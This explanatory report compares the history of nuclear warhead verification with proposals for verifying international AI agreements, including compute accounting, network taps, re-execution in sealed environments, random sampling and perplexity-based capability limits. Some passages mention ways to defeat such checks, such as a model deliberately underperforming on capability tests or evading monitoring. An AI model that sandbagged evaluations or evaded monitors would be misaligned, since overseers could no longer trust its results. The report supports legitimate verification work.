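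In 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START for five years and announced talks on strategic stability. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some American experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on Russia negotiating in good faith about the weapons the treaty left out. President Biden agreed to the five years without conditions. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures a year later, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

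### Where the three largest nuclear powers stand

Russia had offered to keep to New START's central limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement. The United States declined and said it wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months after the treaty expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

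On 16 November 2026 the American ambassador to NATO said that a treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Three days later Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. In a joint declaration they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no date and did not mention negotiations on arms reductions. China has consistently rejected three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

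The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) adds that Ryabkov thought it rash to treat security as only a matter of nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) confirms that no negotiations were under way.

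### Technology, trust and secrecy rules

Researchers such as Tewell and Kowitt often explain the lack of warhead verification in treaties by pointing to what the equipment still cannot do. This explanation fits 1997 best, when the Department of Energy had not worked out how an inspector could trust an information barrier. The table compares later opportunities to adopt warhead verification with the equipment that existed at the time.

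| Opening | Equipment at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| START III framework, 1997 | CIVET prototype, with no agreed way to authenticate it | Talks never began |
| Last years of the Trilateral Initiative, 2000–2002 | A barrier that had measured a real pit in front of Russian officials | No agreement signed |
| New START, 2010 | The AVNG, which gave correct answers at Sarov in 2009 | Inspectors counted deployed warheads only |
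| Extension and stability talks, 2021 | Laboratory tests of preloaded detectors and resonance methods | Russia invaded Ukraine the next year |

Verification equipment improved, but still no treaty adopted warhead verification, which is evidence against immature technology as the explanation. The INF Treaty is also evidence against it, because the parties signed before CargoScan was ready and finished the details later. Immature technology may have made governments less interested in a warhead treaty, but it did not stop any negotiation that had started.

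A more specific version of this explanation is that neither side could trust the equipment. Padilla and colleagues called this the "crux" of warhead verification, and Mayhew and colleagues list equipment authentication among the questions still open when the Trilateral Initiative ended. Under START I, the host could examine a neutron counter and then let inspectors use it and read the screen, because the count is not very sensitive. This solution does not carry over easily to warhead verification, because the host cannot give inspectors the same access to a device that has recorded a warhead's full spectrum.

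The dispute at Votkinsk shows that a treaty can survive serious distrust of a machine, but it is weak evidence about warheads because much less was at stake in an image of an unarmed missile. Distrust of equipment helps explain why the Trilateral Initiative moved slowly. It cannot explain why the START III talks never began, because no treaty negotiation has yet reached the stage where delegations argue over a device for confirming warheads.

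Others blame classification rules. Gottemoeller warns that the Departments of Energy and Defense, and the US government as a whole, would reject measures that revealed too much about American warheads. Britain's strict reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also rules out measures that would reveal too much to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons. The best evidence for this view is the Department of Energy's 1997 ratings of verification options, in which no option gave high confidence unless the governments shared design secrets.

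But governments write most classification rules themselves and have found ways around them. The United States measured a real pit in front of Russian officials in 2000, and under New START the two countries exchanged confidential data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers. Anyone who cites classification as the reason no treaty has adopted warhead verification also has to explain why governments did not go further.

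### When openness helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a reason. They model a bargain between a state that might secretly build weapons and a state that monitors it. The first state will comply if it expects to lose at least as much from cheating as it gains. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the condition is

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k$$

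where $\lambda$ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the new weapons, and $\tau$ is the chance that monitors detect the work if it has not yet succeeded. $S$ is the reward for compliance, which a cheat would lose, $G$ is the advantage the weapons would bring, and $k$ is the cost of the work. (The cheat loses $S$ even if it succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone then learns of the weapons.)

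If $\lambda$ is 10 percent, $S$ is 10, $G$ is 60 and $k$ is 1, monitors must have at least a 44 percent chance of detecting the work. If the weapons would bring an advantage of 80 instead of 60, the minimum rises to 67 percent. Coe and Vaynman illustrate this effect with a ban on nuclear weapons, which needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100 because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power more when the other side has none.

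Too much monitoring can also prevent an agreement. Inspections may reveal weak points in a base or shortages of ammunition, and beyond some level of monitoring, the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. If that level were 60 percent in the example, the two states could agree on the first limit but not on the second. Without this danger, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the state under suspicion can accept as much monitoring as the other state needs.

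Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA report's warning that the more thorough the inspections, "the greater would be the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". They find the same worry in Iraq, which obstructed inspectors after 1991 even though it had no banned weapons left by 1996. Full inspections would have covered Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that guarded him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

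The INF Treaty has been presented as the best case for warhead verification. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round it proposed access to a single missile plant, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing details of permitted ones. The Soviet Union also became more willing to accept inspections, because its political leaders concluded that the armed forces were resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

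This makes the theory harder to separate from politics than the equation implies. A new sensor raised the amount of inspection that was safe, but so did a change in Moscow's judgement of what it had to protect. The reasoning could also become circular if one judged how severe the danger was by whether talks succeeded. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this by looking at what officials wrote at the time, though they had much less Soviet material than American.

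The theory suggests that warhead inspections pose a security risk that better detectors cannot remove. An information barrier can hide a warhead's design, but the inspector still has to visit the site, and could learn where the bunker is, who guards it and when its contents move. That knowledge would greatly help someone attack the bunker, whereas knowing how the warhead works would help little.

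### Launchers, unequal arsenals and political will

Mayhew and colleagues argue that launchers were a good enough proxy for warheads in treaties meant to prevent a surprise attack. The record of existing treaties supports this, and the explanation still applies to current proposals. For example, the Arms Control Association wants the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze their long-range missiles and bombers and add no warheads to them. Inspectors could check much of this with satellites and New START's methods.

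The Helsinki framework is evidence that this explanation is incomplete, since two presidents agreed to negotiate a treaty with measures on warhead inventories and destruction. The number of tactical warheads also can't be reliably inferred from the number of missiles and aircraft, because many of these can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. A treaty on tactical warheads would have needed better verification, but the parties never began negotiating one.

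Unequal stockpiles might help explain why no nuclear treaty has adopted warhead verification. They make a treaty less attractive to one side, so the other has to offer something in return. China gives its smaller arsenal as the reason for refusing to join reductions, and a common limit on all warheads would reduce Russia's lead in tactical weapons. The Soviet Union did accept unequal cuts under the INF Treaty, destroying 1,846 missiles to the United States' 846. Soviet leaders thought the exchange worthwhile because the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

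The most common explanation is a lack of political will. The Arms Control Association blames President Trump for letting New START expire without trying to negotiate a successor. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American research institute, argues more pessimistically that hostile states will not limit the weapons they consider critical and that Washington is reluctant to act when they cheat. The INF Treaty is evidence for both views. It eliminated a whole class of Soviet missiles, but Russia later violated it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

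Politics is the best supported of the six explanations. START III depended on a treaty that collapsed over missile defence, the war in Ukraine ended the hopes of 2021, and the United States refused Putin's offer to keep the limits of New START. Detectors played no part in these failures. Russia accepted close monitoring when it had a strong incentive. It sold the United States uranium from dismantled weapons under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, and let American monitors check documents and take measurements as Russian plants diluted the uranium for reactor fuel.

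Political will was not always enough, however. The Trilateral Initiative began with the support of both governments, but after five years its experts still had not settled how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment. Any failure can also be blamed on "lack of will", so the explanation is useful only when it identifies a particular decision and the reason for it.

### Whether the tools can come first

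If politics determines whether treaties adopt warhead verification, governments might reasonably wait for better relations before funding verification research. People who argue against waiting usually cite the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 the United States had not ratified it. American officials doubted that they could measure the size of Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. That August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Both teams placed sensor cables in the ground close to the explosion and compared the results with seismic readings. The governments signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force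 that December.

The experiment gave negotiators measurements to discuss, and scientists who had expected to meet only as rivals learned to work at each other's test sites. A treaty that had been pending for 14 years became acceptable within about two years. But political leaders had already agreed to the experiment as part of formal talks on testing, so it is better evidence that tools can help governments finish an agreement they already want than that tools can persuade them to seek one.

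The 1989 Black Sea experiment detected a cruise-missile warhead, but it had no support from the US government and changed little. START I, signed in 1991, covered nuclear cruise missiles at sea only through declarations that inspectors could not check. The Helsinki statement still listed these missiles as an unsettled issue in 1997.

Preparation matters more if political openings are brief and hard to predict. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes and domestic unrest can make rivals willing to limit their weapons, and that states that expect deception sometimes respond with intensive verification. Pomper and colleagues have drafted a warhead verification protocol for such an opening. They drew on the more than 15 years American officials spent helping Russia secure its warhead storage sites. Gottemoeller writes in the foreword that "the appetite for negotiation can change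 at any time".

Past timetables suggest that this preparation is worth funding even when no treaty is in sight. The INF parties needed two years after signature to agree on procedures for X-raying missiles without warheads. The Helsinki framework lasted only five years before START II collapsed. Negotiators who had to invent and approve a way to confirm warheads in a similar period would probably still be arguing over the equipment when the opportunity ended.

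## What AI verification proposals take from warhead verification

Some researchers are already preparing this way for agreements on AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines three types of nuclear agreement to help judge how hard it would be to verify rules on AI. Newer proposals borrow specific techniques from warhead inspection.

In these proposals, the prover runs the computers and the verifier checks what they did. The prover must convince the verifier of which models it trained or ran, without revealing anything else about the models, the training data, the code or customers' messages. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that much of the work is the same whatever rules an agreement sets. The verifier has to establish which models, data and code the prover used, so that the two sides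 can run agreed tests on them. It also has to confirm that the prover has no undeclared computing.

The warhead methods mainly had to protect the host's secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that when the object inspected is an AI model, the verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can describe how to make biological weapons may have to contain some of that information, and a prover that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

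### How closely the ideas match

| Warhead verification | AI counterpart | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute with a threshold, such as 500 grams of plutonium | Limit on the computation used for training, or on the share used for research | Close, and with the same weakness |
| Template of a reference item | Cryptographic commitment to a particular model | Close, but stricter, because two copies of a model can be identical |
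| Inspector assigns detectors after the host has preloaded them | Verifier chooses which records to check after the prover has committed to them all | Very close |
| Information barrier | Sealed computers that examine secret records and release only a verdict | Very close, including the doubts about electronics |
| Chain of custody | Tracking chips and guarding the data centre | Looser, because a chip's location does not show what it computed |

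Checking a computing limit is like checking a warhead's attributes, because the verifier checks an agreed number without seeing the secret behind it. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports.

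In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that totals like these are enough. They are weak evidence of what a model can do or what people use it for, just as a mass of plutonium above the threshold need not be a warhead. Lifland answers that almost any restriction short of switching off the chips depends on this accounting, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on computers that nobody was monitoring. They can both be right, since a verifier needs the totals to know that nothing is missing and more detailed information to know what the computing was for.

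A commitment to a model works like a template stored as a hash. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Unlike a warhead template, a digital commitment needs no tolerance that a cheat could exploit. But a match still proves only that two things are the same. If nobody tested the model before the company committed to it, the verifier would not know whether the model was safe, even if every response matched.

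### Two sets of computers that do not trust each other

Cankaya's paper is the clearest example of borrowing a lesson from warhead verification. It advises AI researchers not to spend much effort on a chip that both sides would trust, citing three decades of failure to build such electronics for nuclear treaties.

Each side uses its own processors. Both sets receive the same data, and no result leaves the building unless both sets produce the same one. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. A data diode lets signals travel in only one direction. These parts contain no logic in which someone could hide a function, and either side can take one away to examine in a laboratory.

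Cankaya follows a single request to an AI model through the system:

1. **Capture.** The request enters a group of AI servers through a monitored cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A device called a network tap copies everything that passes. Its circuits are fixed and run no software, so there is little in it to attack.
2. **Commitment.** The tap hashes the traffic in slices and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter gives the prover the same output. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. It keeps the original data and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic contains.
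3. **Challenge.** Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to feed the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment inside its own data centre. If the data are missing or do not match the hash, the prover has failed.
4. **Re-execution.** The environment contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each runs the declared model again on the same request and checks that it gives the recorded answer. Each then checks whether the rules allowed that model and that use.
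5. **Release.** The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive a minimal result, such as the hashes that passed.

The prover commits to every record before it knows which ones the verifier will choose, so it cannot prepare honest records only for the inspection. The preloaded-detector protocol orders its steps for the same reason. Cankaya cites CIVET and TRIS as precedents for the sealed environment.

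Like the information barriers, this system could leak through its own output. A device made by the verifier might hide information in the exact timing of a hash or in the colour of the light. The prover's equipment therefore receives each message, converts it from light to electricity and back, and sends it on at a different time. Another splitter sends the verifier's device a copy of what the prover forwarded, so the prover cannot alter the message unnoticed. A device could still leak one bit through a deliberate failure, and the parties would have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

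Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which nobody can fully inspect. Cankaya proposes that each side control these chips with a much simpler computer that it trusts. This computer gives the powerful chip the request but not the answer that the prover recorded. Without that answer to copy, even a compromised chip can match it only by doing the calculation.

Verification must also let an honest prover pass. AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so a second run may not match the first. Cankaya argues that the prover can solve this by recording a few details, such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chip was processing at once. Even then, a mismatch could come from a cosmic ray or a software error. A prover could use such accidents as an excuse for cheating, but a verifier that treated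 every accident as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The inspectors at NuDiVe had the same problem when they could not tell a mistake from a diversion. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but does not specify what it should involve.

The design also depends on guards and inspections to monitor who enters the data centre, what they touch and whether the taps' cables stay in place. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the computers it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These are targets, since nobody has built the whole system.

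### How many random checks are enough

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the prover's records break the rules, and the verifier checks $n$ of them at random. The chance of finding at least one violation is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If all $n$ checks come back clean, the verifier can ask how large $p$ could be before such luck became implausible. Setting the chance of a clean result to 5 percent gives $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is about $-p$, so $np \approx 3$. With 95 percent confidence, then,

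$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n}$$

The number of tests needed barely depends on the total number of records. Finding at least one of ten fakes among 1,000 warheads took 259 tests, and finding a violation among billions of records takes about 300 if the same share, 1 percent, are violations.

Cankaya's reference case is a company with 200,000 AI chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. The last column applies the percentages to a company of that size.

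| Clean checks in one day | Highest plausible share of violations | Same share as a number of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 170 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 million |

Daily random checks quickly catch persistent, large-scale cheating. If one request in 10,000 broke the rules, 10,000 checks a day would have a 63 percent chance of finding a violation on the first day and a 99.9 percent chance within a week. But a prover that made only 1,000 forbidden requests a day would have about an 81 percent chance of going a year without the verifier checking any of them. Random checks therefore suit rules about large-scale work much better than rules against rare but dangerous uses.

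The rule also requires complete records and checks that always detect a violation. If the checks detect only half of the violations they examine, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Re-execution should reliably show which model ran. But deciding whether an answer helped someone commit fraud requires judgement, and Cankaya would leave that to other AI systems, which can make mistakes or be tricked.

Choosing $n$ is partly political. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from a technical expert. Each inspection would give some assurance that a tremor had been an earthquake rather than a nuclear test, but it would also give the inspectors a chance to spy.

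As a fallback, Cankaya proposes replacing the sealed computers with zero-knowledge proofs, so that none of the verifier's devices touch the secret data. One published system needs 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A hundred chips, only 0.05 percent of the company's total, could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, which would be enough to show that the violation rate is below 0.03 percent. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

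### A neutral data centre and six layers

A 2025 Oxford report by Harack and colleagues proposes a different arrangement. The prover runs its work on hardware that produces commitments the verifier can trust. The prover later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where the data can be checked against the commitments to see whether they are the originals. The agreed tests then run there without revealing either side's secrets.

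Harack's design differs from Cankaya's mainly in where the examination takes place. Cankaya would keep secret data inside the prover's building, even when it is encrypted, but acknowledges that putting an evaluation environment in every data centre creates more places where secrets could leak. Harack's single neutral centre is easier to guard, but the prover has to move its most valuable secrets there. Harack's design also needs trustworthy hardware to make the commitments, and Cankaya's cross-checked taps are one way to provide it.

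Part of this already works between organisations that trust each other more than rival states do. Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a demonstration in which the parties inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration relied on technologies like confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that shields data while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this approach is ready to use at scale for commercial models, but its designers did not build it to withstand a great power, and Harack would not rely on it to protect state secrets. Harack mentions no attempt to cheat during the demonstration, which makes it more like the 2000 demonstration with a real pit at Los Alamos than like Field Test 34.

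Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for rules on computations that use thousands of chips for several months. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs its own activity for confidential analysis | Both sides have to trust the chip's makers |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with what the prover declared | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
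| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers may expose a violation | Depends on how well people lie |
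| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own evidence | Hard for third parties to check |

If six independent layers each had a 40 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 95 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some could fail together. If only a few loyal people knew of the violation, whistleblower programmes and interviews might both fail, leaving four layers with a combined 87 percent chance of catching it.

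The layers that involve people are closest to being ready, and intelligence gathering has played a similar part in every nuclear treaty since SALT I. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

### What exists so far

| Component | Status |
|---|---|
| Running agreed code on several parties' private data | OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic have demonstrated it |
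| Proving that a committed model gave a response | Anthropic has built a prototype |
| Detecting undeclared training from a chip's electric current | Works in a laboratory test |
| Re-running a model's calculation exactly | Cankaya has a proof of concept for one small model |
| Network taps with cross-checking processors | Ordinary taps are on sale, but this version still needs engineering tests |
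| Sealed environment with rival sets of computers | Design only |
| Jointly overseen neutral data centre | Design only |

Anthropic has made FlashProve open source. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. That rules out proving every response. But if the figure means the computation needed for a proof relative to that needed for the response, proving one response in 10,000 would add less than 1 percent to the total computation.

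The best evidence so far for the analog layer is a laboratory test of a sensor, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson clipped a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a program on the current from when the chip was idle or answering requests, and the program then raised an alarm at anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recorded intervals that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated hidden training with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

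It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is too few to estimate the rate well, but at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 an hour. The method also has the reference-item problem, because the monitor needs a recording of permitted work to compare against. Kimpson found that if the operator secretly trained a model while making that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of trouble.

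Most of these tools check inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training is harder to monitor because thousands of chips exchange huge amounts of data. Cankaya's taps would have to surround the whole cluster or copy the traffic on cables inside it, which carry much more data. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in checking inference alone, which could support a complete pause on training, but warns against devoting most of the effort to it. Checking that training stays within a limit is harder, but would let some training continue.

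David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted uses.

### Advice from two nuclear specialists

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon offer AI researchers advice from the nuclear field. They think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it, and they expect the same for AI. Even excellent technical work still has to lead to a diplomatic agreement and a lasting institution.

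They also find that people writing about AI mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Arms control treaties let states check each other's compliance with negotiated limits, and each treaty needs its own methods. Cankaya's system is of the second kind, because it has to work between two governments that both have secrets to protect.

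Their first recommendation is to avoid worst-case thinking. The more damage a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to set aside the worst possibilities, as the United States found with its fear of a Soviet first strike. This advice is hard to reconcile with Cankaya's paper, where the prover may be a government conspiring with all of its companies and with some of the best hackers in the world at its disposal. That is a sensible standard for testing equipment, but governments that insisted on meeting it before signing an agreement might never sign one. Cankaya relaxes the standard in one respect by assuming that a cheat wants to stay hidden, so a verifier has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, not physically impossible.

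Panda and McKeon describe definitions and mechanics as annoying but critical. START I, for example, needed detailed rules just for measuring a missile's cover. Lifland's reports would need a rule for whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts as AI research or safety research. Without one, two honest companies could publish figures that can't be compared.

They also urge researchers to do the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and to assemble technical advisers. They propose an exchange between verification experts for this, because they think the nuclear and AI communities need to talk more.

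## Where verifying AI differs from verifying warheads

An AI model is a file of numbers, while a warhead is a heavy, radioactive object made from rare material. Some of the differences between them help the verifier, although critics of the comparison usually argue that these differences make AI harder to verify.

### Copying

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Anyone with access to it and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are radioactive and fairly rare, but a copy of a model gives off no radiation. A rule requiring a company to delete a model would be almost impossible to verify, because inspectors who watched the deletion would not know whether other copies existed.

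Inspectors can miss undeclared warheads, but a secret copy of an AI model is even harder to find because it fits on a disk and needs no bunker or guards. Running the copy takes chips, though not always many. At the rate in Cankaya's reference case, about a dozen chips could answer a million requests a day. Training a frontier model still takes thousands of chips for months. Inspectors who count chips can therefore check limits on training and large-scale use much better than limits on possession.

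Copying also makes late detection less useful. Inspectors who find a hidden warhead can have it destroyed, but nobody can recall a model that has spread. Daley writes that a system that finds a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model provides "information, not a warning". The IAEA could tolerate some delay. Its older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear sites, but according to Baker, every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon.

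AI models are easy to copy, which makes verification harder overall but helps the verifier in one way. The prover can put a copy in a sealed environment for thousands of tests while the original stays in use, which no host can do with a warhead.

### Exactness

A warhead template needs a tolerance because radiation counts vary, whereas a computer can repeat a calculation exactly.

In practice, this works only if the second computer does the calculations in the same order. A computer that keeps four digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice gets 1,000, because it rounds 1,000.4 down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001.

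A language model chooses each word by comparing scores, so a tiny rounding difference can change the choice when two words are almost tied. The rest of the answer may then change too. If this happened once in 10,000 words, nearly 10 percent of honest 1,000-word answers would fail an exact comparison. Checking 10,000 such answers a day would produce about 950 false alarms.

The verifier could instead check one word at a time, giving the chip the recorded answer up to that point and asking only for the next word. A near-tie between two words would then cause one mismatch instead of changing the rest of the answer. To stop a compromised chip from copying the answer, the computer that controls it would have to withhold each recorded word until the chip had chosen its own. The parties would still have to agree on a small tolerance for mismatches. AI verification is easier in this respect because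 they can reduce that tolerance by recording the chip type and software, whereas nobody can make radioactive decay less random.

### The reference item

Template matching needs a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine. For a new AI model, a commitment made when training starts can replace that trusted warhead. The prover commits to the code and data, and both sides contribute to the random numbers that set the model's starting point, so the prover can't begin with a secretly trained model. During training, the prover saves snapshots and commits to each one. The verifier later picks some intervals between snapshots at random and has them rerun.

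Re-running 60 of 1,000 intervals would take 6 percent of the original computation. It would almost certainly expose a prover that had used undeclared data in 50 of the 1,000, but would have only a 6 percent chance of finding a single altered interval.

Even if every interval matched, the verifier would know only that the committed data produced this model. The company could have trained another model on undeclared chips, or continued training this one after the last snapshot. It could also have trained this model on text written by an undeclared, more capable model, and committed to that text honestly. The declared model would then pick up some of the other model's abilities. The commitment solves the reference problem for a declared training run, but it can't show that the declaration is complete. It also doesn't help with models trained before the agreement, whose histories would be as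 hard to prove as those of warheads already in storage.

### What counts as too capable

A warhead inspector checks whether an object matches a reference item, and the parties can define a match by agreeing on a measurement and a tolerance. The inspector does not have to work out how destructive the weapon is. Many people want AI agreements to limit what models can do, but a model's capabilities are much harder to define than a match.

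AI companies argued about one possible yardstick in late 2026. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own scores and hoped they would help the industry set shared safety standards. The usual definition is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

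where $N$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a test text, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. The quantity $L$ is the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built on this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

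Perplexity would be fairly easy to verify. The parties could agree on a test text, and sealed computers could calculate a committed model's score without releasing anything else. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that the score leaves out too much. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

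*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) give figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is a combined score for capability after all training.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
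| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) finds a larger gap between loss and capability in OpenAI's data, which show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If that is right, a limit just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models. The data may be slightly misleading, because during that time OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and it tested on only a small amount of text.

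Kaplan's second objection, as 凤凰网 reports it, is that a company could change its training methods so that a model scores worse without being weaker, and lose almost nothing by doing so. Making a strong model look weak to evade a capability limit is usually easier than making a fake warhead look real. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

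Scores from different companies are also not directly comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,050. If one splits the text into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their average losses per token are 0.875 and 0.70, so a limit of 0.75 would stop only the second model. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

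The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to track loss together with overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These extra measures relate more directly to what people fear than loss or perplexity does, but they are harder to verify. For example, a model might deliberately do badly on a capability test, and the companies would need to agree on how to measure evasion.

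Limits on computing have the same weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* notes that training methods differ in how much capability they produce from a given amount of computation, and Daley adds that more efficient methods could let a permitted run produce what the limit was meant to prevent. The parties can verify a precise number, but they would have to keep changing it to match the same level of capability. This difference from warheads probably does the most to make rules about AI capability hard to verify.

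### The computer as instrument and object

In warhead verification, the computer only takes measurements, so parties that don't trust it can use an old processor or Kowitt's 500 analog components instead. In AI verification, the computers being checked are among the most complex in the world, and simple ones couldn't do their job. A chip that logs its own activity also has the weakness that TRIS had when it calculated its own hash, because altered hardware could produce a clean record.

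An AI verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's chip, because the data can be moved to a second computer that repeats the work. This is why Cankaya's design can use rival sets of computers. By contrast, a warhead inspector can't reproduce the host's warhead on trusted equipment.

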